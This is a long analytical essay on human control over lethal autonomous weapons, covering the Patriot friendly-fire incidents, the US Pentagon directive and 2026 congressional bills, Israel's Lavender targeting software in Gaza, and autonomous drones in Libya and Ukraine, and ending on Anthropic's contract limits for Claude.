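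The Tornado's crew died although humans made the decision to fire. They had a minute to decide, a wrong label on the screen and nobody to ask, so automation bias was almost part of their training. In the F/A-18's case, people were supervising the Patriot but did not realise what it was about to do. Limiting the Patriot to targeting equipment would not have saved any of the three airmen, because its software had labelled both aircraft as missiles.

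A senior review might have caught some of these problems. Reviewers must check the controls, the training and the risk to anything that is not a target, which are roughly the areas where the inquiries found failings. Exempt weapons must meet similar standards, but three senior officials do not have to confirm that they do. Defence is usually automated because humans are too slow to stop a missile. That is a good reason to automate the gun, but it does not justify exempting it from a review that takes place long before the battle. A better argument for the exemption is that armed forces have decades of experience with such weapons, though this argument is weaker for a new gun than for an old one with old software.

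### A procedure or a limit?

Supporters of the directive think a single fixed standard would be a mistake, because a ship's crew under missile attack and a drone pilot watching a house for hours need different controls. Horowitz says his team wrote the 2023 version to adapt to new technology. The law of war also applies regardless of the directive, and lawyers have to review whether each weapon complies with that law. In another 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated targeting could let weapons strike more accurately and kill fewer civilians. The government does not support a ban and has resisted a binding treaty in the Geneva talks.

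The directive also gives developers a clear route to approval. According to Lawfare, it only identifies which weapons need extra scrutiny, and neither prohibits nor permits any specific type. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that advocates and experts welcomed the revision because it replaced a vague process with one that people could follow, including a flowchart, while adding no major new limits on development.

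Human Rights Watch called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which worked on the same review, warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop.

The critics are right that the directive forbids nothing, though its review procedure can still stop a bad weapon. Much of the review concerns whether the weapon does what its commander intends. If a commander intends to kill every armed man in a district, a machine that does so reliably passes that part of the review. Only the law of war limits what the commander may intend. The directive might satisfy someone who worries mainly about malfunctions, provided the reviews take place, but it contains no rule that machines should never decide to kill.

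It would not satisfy supporters of the remorse rule either, unless they count a commander's general approval as the kill decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand expressed a similar view when she told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

### Bills to write limits into law

The executive branch can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Congress has so far mostly asked for information. Existing laws require notice of waivers, notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, and a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

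In 2026 some members of Congress tried to go further, partly because the Pentagon had punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes separate bills from Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, and another from Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam. Two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the most successful bill on 8 June. Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the agreement of the Republican majority, approved a draft of the annual defence bill that included much of their bill.

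The committee's text would make the senior review a legal requirement. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. Such records would have helped the Patriot inquiries, and would make it harder for an army to claim that nobody knew why a machine fired.

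The text still would not ban autonomous weapons, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists the controls a weapon must have, but does not specify how much judgment a human must exercise in using those controls. It would ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but leaves out Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. According to NOTUS, it would also ban using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

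The House committee's version was weaker. It required the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but left most of the details to the department.

None of this was law by early December. On 8 December the House and Senate each released a version of the defence bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The committee's broader limits will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

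## Lavender and the approval of targets chosen by software

Software that only recommends targets may fall outside the US directive. It also appears to satisfy the rule that only humans may decide to kill, as long as a human approves each target. Israel's army used such software, called Lavender, in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The army and some of the officers who used Lavender give very different accounts of what the approval involved.

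### How a score became a target

Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, described the system for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian website, and its sister publication Local Call. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, whom he did not name. All had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. By their account, the process went roughly like this:

1. The army trained the software on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group.
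2. The software searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for similar characteristics. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
3. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.
4. An officer checked that the person was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
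5. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", sent an alert when the man entered his family's home. The air force could then bomb the house, subject to a check on the expected civilian deaths.

A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and what might raise a person's score, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often.

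One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that the army lowered the threshold on days when it had run out of targets, and that superiors kept shouting for more. At its peak the system produced 37,000 potential targets. At times the definition of a Hamas operative was so broad that the software picked out police officers and civil defence workers.

In earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long review of the evidence on each one. In this war it decided to target every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior members whom it had not routinely tracked. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that the software had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. After that, the officers said, nobody required them to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the software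 had picked someone. B., who said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", spent about 20 seconds on each name and processed dozens a day.

The officers knew that Lavender sometimes picked out militants' relatives, or people who shared a militant's name and nickname. B. thought most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or a stranger. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to select civilians who communicated in similar ways.

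According to two of the officers, the army also allowed attacks expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said this number fell to five after the first week and later rose again. A fixed allowance would conflict with the duty to judge the proportionality of each attack individually.

### The army's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject these claims. In a statement published in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. They said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack, and that they had no AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict whether someone was one.

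In the same statement, the IDF said its procedures require an assessment of the military advantage and expected harm to civilians for each target, and that it does not attack if the harm would be excessive. It said most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that when pilots dropped unguided bombs, the aircraft's computer calculated a release point to make them accurate. The IDF denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons in houses, hospitals and schools.

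In a longer article (2024, last updated 19 October 2026), the IDF sets out who approves a target. A trained analyst must identify the target, using the intelligence behind any suggestion from the software. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the identification. A third person, a commander, considers legal and humanitarian advice and decides whether to attack. Being listed in the Lavender database cannot be the only basis for treating someone as a target, however accurate the database is. The army must also take feasible precautions before the attack.

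The IDF argues that it needs such tools because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them among civilians. It says software helps an analyst find the latest relevant intelligence, which makes mistakes less likely. The analyst could have found the same information without it, but more slowly.

### What later evidence supports

Much of the army's reply is about its rules, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts of the independent check could be accurate, because officers can skip a check that their orders require.

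The officers and the IDF directly contradict each other over whether the army uses software to predict who is a militant. The IDF's denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre. In footage that Abraham obtained, the lecturer described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and he insisted that people made the decisions. He did not name Lavender, but the system he described, which the army had already used in 2021, closely resembles the one the officers used.

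Other reporters have confirmed that AI helped to produce targets. A New York Times investigation that drew on nine senior Israeli and American security officials found that Israel had used AI to compile lists of potential airstrike targets, according to Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. An intelligence official told the Washington Post, in an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on any recommendation. This supports the IDF's claim that a human approves targets, but not its claim that the human examines the evidence.

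The quality of the data is also in doubt. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's findings, reports that Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, to mean a bomb. An internal audit found that the software could not distinguish intercepted conversations about bombs from those about fruit.

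The 20-second review remains disputed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, it suggests that the army's use of Lavender instead reflected how much certainty its commanders demanded. It does not explain why B. would have misdescribed his own work, but his figure is one officer's estimate for one kind of target at one stage of the war, and he may not have been typical. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the army's systems.

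### What the reported figures would mean

These calculations are based on the reported figures and are not findings about what happened. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks. With an error rate of 10 per cent, 3,700 people would be on the list wrongly. This is not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because it did not attack everyone on the list.

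The error rate is uncertain. If the sample had contained 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 people listed. A bigger problem is that the army tested the software once and then kept moving the threshold. Lowering it adds people who look less like known militants, so the full list probably contained a higher proportion of mistakes than the sample. The check also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed many civilians, so some of the people counted as correctly identified may have been civilians.

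The check for a male voice would catch almost none of these mistakes, because a civilian man on the list would pass every time.

A proper review might have been possible. Checking the list at half an hour a name would have taken 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could have finished in about 23 days. B.'s workload also suggests there was time, since an officer who approved 60 names a day at 20 seconds each would have spent only 20 minutes a day on it. If the army could have spared the analysts, the 20-second check would also have broken the legal duty to verify targets.

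### Who decided?

If B. described his work accurately, he complied with a rule that only humans may decide to kill, because he was human and every bombing of a house had some human's approval. He would also have complied with the remorse rule if that required only a capacity for remorse. But he knew almost nothing about the man he was approving as a target except the sound of the man's voice, so even a scrupulous officer would have had no particular reason to hesitate.

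The people who set the threshold had more influence over who died. By lowering it a few points, they could add thousands of people to the list without looking at any of them. Another officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision, and noted that senior commanders did not make such decisions.

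Setting a threshold is a human decision to kill whoever fits a description, and commanders have always accepted some risk of error, as a defender of the system could point out. But it is a decision about what rate of mistakes to accept. That would not satisfy Asaro, who wants a human to judge the legitimacy of killing in every case, or most other supporters of the rule, who presumably expect the person approving an attack to have some reason to think that the target is a fighter.

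### Experiments on advice from machines

The officers said they stopped checking because the software was usually right. Automation bias often develops this way. Kahn and her co-authors cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate version of Lavender might therefore have made the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

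Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people change a decision to kill when a machine disagrees. To make the task feel serious, the researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second and with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

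The robot's opinions were random. It had told participants that it could make mistakes, and they never learned whether an answer was right. The first experiment tested 135 students, and the second tested 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

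After a disagreement, the online adults did worse than if they had tossed a coin. It made little difference whether the robot looked human or was a box with cameras that answered in text.

The participants were unsure of their memories and had good reason to defer to a partner they believed was better at the task, but they were wrong to believe this without evidence. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability well above their own. No group received advice from a human, so the study cannot show that people trust machines more than they trust each other. Participants also showed some restraint, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse.

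*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared machine and human advisers in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

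Respondents changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it is not comparable with the results of the robot experiments. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with respondents' knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to be most at risk when they know just enough about AI to be impressed by it. When advisers were described as well tested, however, respondents were more likely to follow a human than an AI.

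### Would trained officers do better?

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that people tend to defer to a confident machine when they are unsure, even when they believe the stakes are high, but not how often an intelligence officer would do so. Holbrook's team acknowledges that its task does not resemble real military procedures and wants someone to repeat the work with soldiers and police. An officer has expertise and can look up more evidence, but he does the same task every day for months and may be exhausted or grieving, and under orders to produce more targets.

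The closest available test is the 2026 study by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey, all aged 25 or under with some university education. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. Describing the adviser as well tested made the cadets nearly twice as likely to change their answers, but made almost no difference to the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way.

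Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public, and the earlier survey had found that people who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers. The cadets also took the test three years later, all came from one country and had volunteered for a little course credit.

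Training may well help, but nobody in these studies had to approve an attack on a real person. Training can also teach people to trust the software, as it did with the Patriot crews, so an army would have to train people specifically to doubt it.

### Can such software protect civilians?

People can also trust a machine too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. In the nine-country survey, among people with little confidence in their own ability, the proportion who used AI advice well rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

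B. defended Lavender by saying that he trusted a statistical method far more than he would trust a soldier whose friend had just been killed. This is Arkin's argument that machines do not kill out of anger. But B. also said that the machine "did it coldly", and that this made it easier. Software may well have prevented some revenge killings, but it also helped the officers approve many more attacks than they could have prepared themselves.

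The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made its targeting more accurate. It made a similar claim for the Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that critics called that system unproven at best. The IDF's article gives no figures for errors or civilian deaths with and without the software. Such a comparison would be difficult anyway because, according to the officers, the army began accepting more civilian deaths at about the same time.

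The evidence that decision-support systems save time is much better. Using one called Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps found targets about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short period.

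Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. This could happen in some wars, but in Gaza, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December 2023, and the war was still going on the following summer.

An army could also use the time that software saves to examine each target more carefully. If the software gathers the evidence in a minute, an analyst can spend the next half hour looking for signs that the person is a civilian. The technology allows this, but the officers in Abraham's report said they were under pressure to find more targets.

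### What would make approval real

An officer's approval is worth something only if the officer could discover a mistake and stop the attack because of it. For software that recommends people as targets, meaningful human control would require at least the following:

- **Time.** The officer needs long enough to read the evidence, and the time allowed should depend on how difficult the case is and not on how many targets the air force wants that day.
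- **Independent evidence.** The officer must be able to check the recommendation against something other than the software's score, such as the original intercepts or recent surveillance. Holbrook and his co-authors suggest making people think before they see the machine's advice. That may help, but their own participants had already given an answer and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. They could not look at the symbol again.
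- **Freedom to refuse.** Rejecting a target must not harm the officer's career or require more paperwork than approving it. An officer with a daily quota is not free in this sense.
- **Answerability.** A named person must be responsible for each approval, and the army must record what that person saw. The IDF's procedure involves an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander, but three signatures add little if each person assumes that one of the others examined the evidence.

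An army could test its approval procedure by adding known civilians to the target list, with safeguards to prevent any attack on them, and counting how many its officers approve as targets. Officers who checked only for a male voice would approve every man among them.

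## Drones that complete an attack without an operator in Libya and Ukraine

The officers who used Lavender could have rejected a target, but nobody can do so once a drone has lost its radio link. The drone must then abandon the attack, continue towards a target that a human has already chosen, or find a target itself. Both sides in Ukraine now use many drones that can continue towards a chosen target. Drones have also reportedly found their own targets in Libya and Ukraine, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headlines.

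### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, during Libya's civil war, forces of the UN-recognised government broke out of Tripoli with Turkish help and drove back the army of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes, as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

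*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reprints the passage, which establishes less than people often suppose. The panel attributed the attacks to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles *or*" autonomous weapons, so ordinary piloted drones may have carried them out. It wrote that the weapons did not need a link to an operator, but it did not say that they were working without one at the time, and an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand. The panel did not report that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone. It mentioned "significant casualties", but apparently among Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft systems, and it did not separate the effects of the different drones. Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, pointed out that the fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles.

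In an article about the report in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn wrote that "*if* anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case (quoted in KPBS, 2021). *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes the episode without this condition, as one of the first documented cases of autonomous weapons making targeting decisions without direct human control. It also dates the episode to 2021, the year of the UN report.

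Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to identify targets, while McDonald thought we do not know whether they did. A witness could not have told, because, as Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is operating autonomously or under remote control. Finding out would require the drone's settings or an account from whoever launched it.

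The panel also described a Turkish jamming system that disabled Haftar's drones. Jamming has since become the main reason for giving drones more autonomy.

### Why software took over the end of the flight

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by watching video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio, and an enemy can jam both. Jammers are usually near what they protect, so the pilot often loses the video as the drone nears its target.

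Terminal guidance lets a drone complete an attack after its pilot loses the link. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and locks on to it while the link still works. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, so jamming the link after lock-on no longer protects the target.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module of this kind called the TFL-1. In July 2026, it and the drone maker TAF Industries completed official registration of an FPV attack drone with the module, the Kolibri 10 Advance. According to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку*, the drone can finish an attack after locking on even if Russian jamming cuts the link in the last part of the flight. On 1 December, Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reported that the company was combining with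 a camera maker to produce more autonomy systems, and that their first thermal cameras for drones were due in 2027.

With a drone like this, a human picks the target seconds before impact. The drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as the software stays on the vehicle the pilot chose. If that vehicle passes behind trees and the software starts tracking a different one on the other side, the software has selected the target, although nobody meant it to.

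Other drones are designed to blur the line between piloted and autonomous weapons. In March 2026, a Ukrainian brigade described using Bumblebee drones, from a company belonging to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They can tell a particular target from others, lock on to it and attack it, with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026), an interview with The Fourth Law's communications director.

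It is unclear how well these systems work, because good public figures on hit rates are lacking. The scale of their use is a little clearer. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until last summer the two sides had used machine vision on a large scale only to hold a target that an operator had already chosen. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but she thought hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

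### Drones that reportedly chose for themselves

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described a test from two years earlier to New Scientist. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line, reportedly near the town of Chasiv Yar, and switched to an AI setting called "Terminator mode", in which they were supposed to find and attack anything within a set area. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

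If Kokhanovskyy is right, no human chose any of the people who died. But he makes drones for a living, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The autonomous drones sent back no video. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is plausible, but something else on the front line could have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test, and a Ukrainian commander said his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

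The evidence is better for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and similar drones. They found cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and the group of about six drones had transmitted nothing by radio. The drones carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The Molniya's computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could view the pictures of terrain that kept the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of object the software would recognise and attack.

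The investigators think an operator sent the drone to that petrol station and the software then chose a target there, probably a propane tank. The drone missed and, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), failed to steer around a nearby building. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

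These findings come from one side in the war, and the reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, not the wreck of the one that killed. Still, the missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone at the end, though weaker evidence that the machine decided to kill. A human chose the petrol station, and no human or machine seems to have picked out the three people who died. The kill decision arguably belonged to whoever sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and the software only chose where to aim. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop", but that description fits only the last part of the flight.

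Three days before the attack, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that such drones might escape ordinary early-warning equipment, another advantage of radio silence. Ukraine said that Russia had been testing them there since May. Ukraine has been testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those tests had been reported by late August. In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' view that armies had used drones capable of independent strikes in select cases but had not yet deployed them widely.

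Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine officially fields no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, the prohibition would cover the TFL-1, which Ukraine has registered for military use, so it presumably means that AI may not choose the target at that stage. The statement about fielding is compatible with the Crimean tests only if testing a weapon does not count as fielding it, though a test could also kill someone.

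### Where the kill decision falls

Three drone designs could be used to attack an armoured vehicle with soldiers inside and no civilians nearby. They differ in how long before the attack a human makes the last decision. In the first, a pilot locks on to the vehicle from 500 metres away, and the drone, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, reaches it 18 seconds later. In the second, an operator marks an area and a type of target, and the drone attacks the first match it finds, perhaps 20 minutes after launch. In the third, the operator gives much the same instructions, but the drone keeps searching for hours.

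Drones of the third kind date back at least to Israel's Harpy, from the 1980s. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, waiting for an enemy anti-aircraft radar to switch on. Its target profile is a radar signal, and Kallenborn remarked that a child walking down the street will not be carrying a high-powered radar. Software that works from camera images might mistake the same child for a soldier.

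| Design | Last human decision | Time to impact | What the human knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human locks on | Attack this vehicle | 18 seconds | What the vehicle looks like now |
| Human marks an area and a target type | Attack an armoured vehicle near this village | About 20 minutes | What was near the village recently |
| Drone searches for hours | Attack any armoured vehicle that turns up | Up to nine hours | What was there before launch, and a guess about the rest of the day |

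In 18 seconds the crew could climb out and surrender, and a drone that had lost its link to the operator would still kill them, as would an artillery shell already in flight. In 20 minutes one column can leave and another can arrive. In nine hours the front line can move, and the next armoured vehicle on the road may belong to the side that launched the drone.

The different wordings of the rule treat the designs as follows.

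| Wording | Human locks on | Area and target type | Search for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2009: no armed autonomous systems | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| ICRAC, 2009: no machine decisions to kill | Permits | Forbids, unless marking the area was the decision | Same |
| Gubrud | Permits | Forbids, as approval in advance | Forbids |
| Asaro | Permits if the pilot judged the killing legitimate | Forbids | Forbids |
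| Meaningful human control | Permits if the pilot had a clear view and enough time | Depends on the limits | Hard to satisfy |
| ICRC | Permits | Permits within tight limits | Probably forbids, because of the duration |
| US directive | Semi-autonomous; no senior review | Allowed after senior review | Allowed after senior review |
| Remorse rule, capacity only | Permits | Permits if the operator made the decision | Same |

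Almost everyone would accept the first design, and most campaigners would reject both of the others. Only the wordings that set limits distinguish between a 20-minute search and a nine-hour one. The stricter versions treat the two the same, which is a weakness because the chance that something has changed grows with every hour, and these versions give an army no reason to prefer the shorter search.

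The three designs also differ in how much their users learn about an attack, and so in how much remorse they can feel. A pilot who locks on has seen the vehicle and may remember it. Whoever launched the ten quadcopters had to send another drone to learn whether the attack had killed anyone. People cannot feel remorse for a death they never hear about, so a drone that reports nothing back removes the user's remorse as well as their restraint.

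### Loopholes

An army can keep a human decision in every attack while making that decision earlier and broader, approving first "this truck", then "trucks on this road", then "trucks in this district until Friday". Each step looks small, and the army can still point to the officer who decided. This defence is already available for the Zaporizhzhia attack, because someone chose the petrol station. A rule can prevent this only by limiting how long before the attack the decision may be made and how large an area it may cover. In 2021 the ICRC proposed limits of this kind, in a statement that Rešlová reprints. It said then that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians and under close supervision, but few of these conditions applied to the attack on the petrol station.

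Another way around the rule is to name equipment as the target while people are inside or beside it. US policy already exempts some weapons aimed at equipment from senior review. A drone programmed to attack trucks will also kill their drivers. The Russian software was apparently searching for propane tanks. A stricter rule would treat every vehicle as occupied unless there was good reason to think it empty. Armies would resist this because it would stop them from using autonomous weapons against most of the vehicles they want to attack.

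The third loophole is an exception that allows autonomy only when the radio link fails. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, so the exception would not be limited to emergencies. A commander can usually guess where the link will fail and send the drone there. An army could also build the drone without an antenna, so that the exception applies from launch.

If a drone that loses contact may only finish an attack on a target that a human has locked on to, the exception adds seconds of autonomy, but if it may look for a new target, a piloted drone becomes an autonomous weapon whenever the enemy jams it. A workable rule would require a drone to break off the attack if it loses its link before a human has locked on to a target. The army would lose some drones and miss some targets as a result. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a software update could switch the search for new targets back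 on.

### The case for letting the drone finish

Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion by a larger country, and its soldiers die when their drones miss. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival with ethics. Grey and Segerie set out the related argument that even people who object to autonomous weapons have to ask whether holding back alone is ethical if the enemy gains a decisive advantage.

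Missed strikes also harm people, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot still carries explosives and has to come down somewhere. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army needs five drones to hit one vehicle under jamming but only two with terminal guidance. To hit 100 vehicles, it would launch 200 drones instead of 500, and 100 would go astray instead of 400. The army might still launch 500 and hit 250 vehicles, but even then only 250 drones would go astray.

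Defenders also want to keep soldiers out of danger. Mukhina (2026) reports in *War's next tech leap* that Fedorov, who built up Ukraine's drone forces, has launched an "Army of Robots" to put machines in the deadliest roles. But her example is a machine-gun turret on a ground robot, which an operator controls with a tablet from a shelter sometimes hundreds of metres away. The operator is safer and still chooses whom to shoot. Keeping soldiers out of danger therefore requires autonomy only where remote control fails.

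These arguments are strong for terminal guidance, where the pilot has already chosen the target and the software only keeps jamming from stopping the attack. They are much weaker for a drone that searches an area and selects a target no human has chosen. Self-defence does not settle the matter either, because the law on how to fight is the same for both sides, and Russia can use any exception that Ukraine claims.

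### The case against

McAuliffe worries that the pressure to deploy more autonomous drones will push aside human decisions about proportionality and sparing civilians. The Terminator test illustrates her concern, because a drone told to kill everything it finds in an area cannot accept a surrender or spare a medic unless someone has programmed it to. InternetUA also warns that such drones could hit friendly troops, and notes that nobody knows how well the quadcopters chose their targets compared with human pilots.

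Heller's comparison with barrage fire would apply here if the area contained only enemy soldiers. But unlike a barrage, which lands where someone aimed it, a drone searches for targets, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are the least able to hide from it.

Gubrud fears that automated forces could escalate a fight before anyone intervenes, a concern also raised in Small Wars Journal. Nothing reported from Ukraine shows this happening, perhaps because the two armies were already fighting as hard as they could. Escalation is a more serious worry on a tense border in peacetime.

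The journal's point about records is more immediate, because a drone without a link may leave neither video nor an operator who remembers the flight. If it works properly, it also destroys its onboard memory on impact. Investigators learned as much as they did about the drones over Zaporizhzhia partly because some failed to explode.

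## Anthropic's refusal to allow its AI in fully autonomous weapons

Armies buy much of their software from private companies, which can set conditions in the contract. Anthropic's contract with the US military barred the use of its Claude language models in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop that term, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a risk to national security.

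### What the company would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin describes its terms in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

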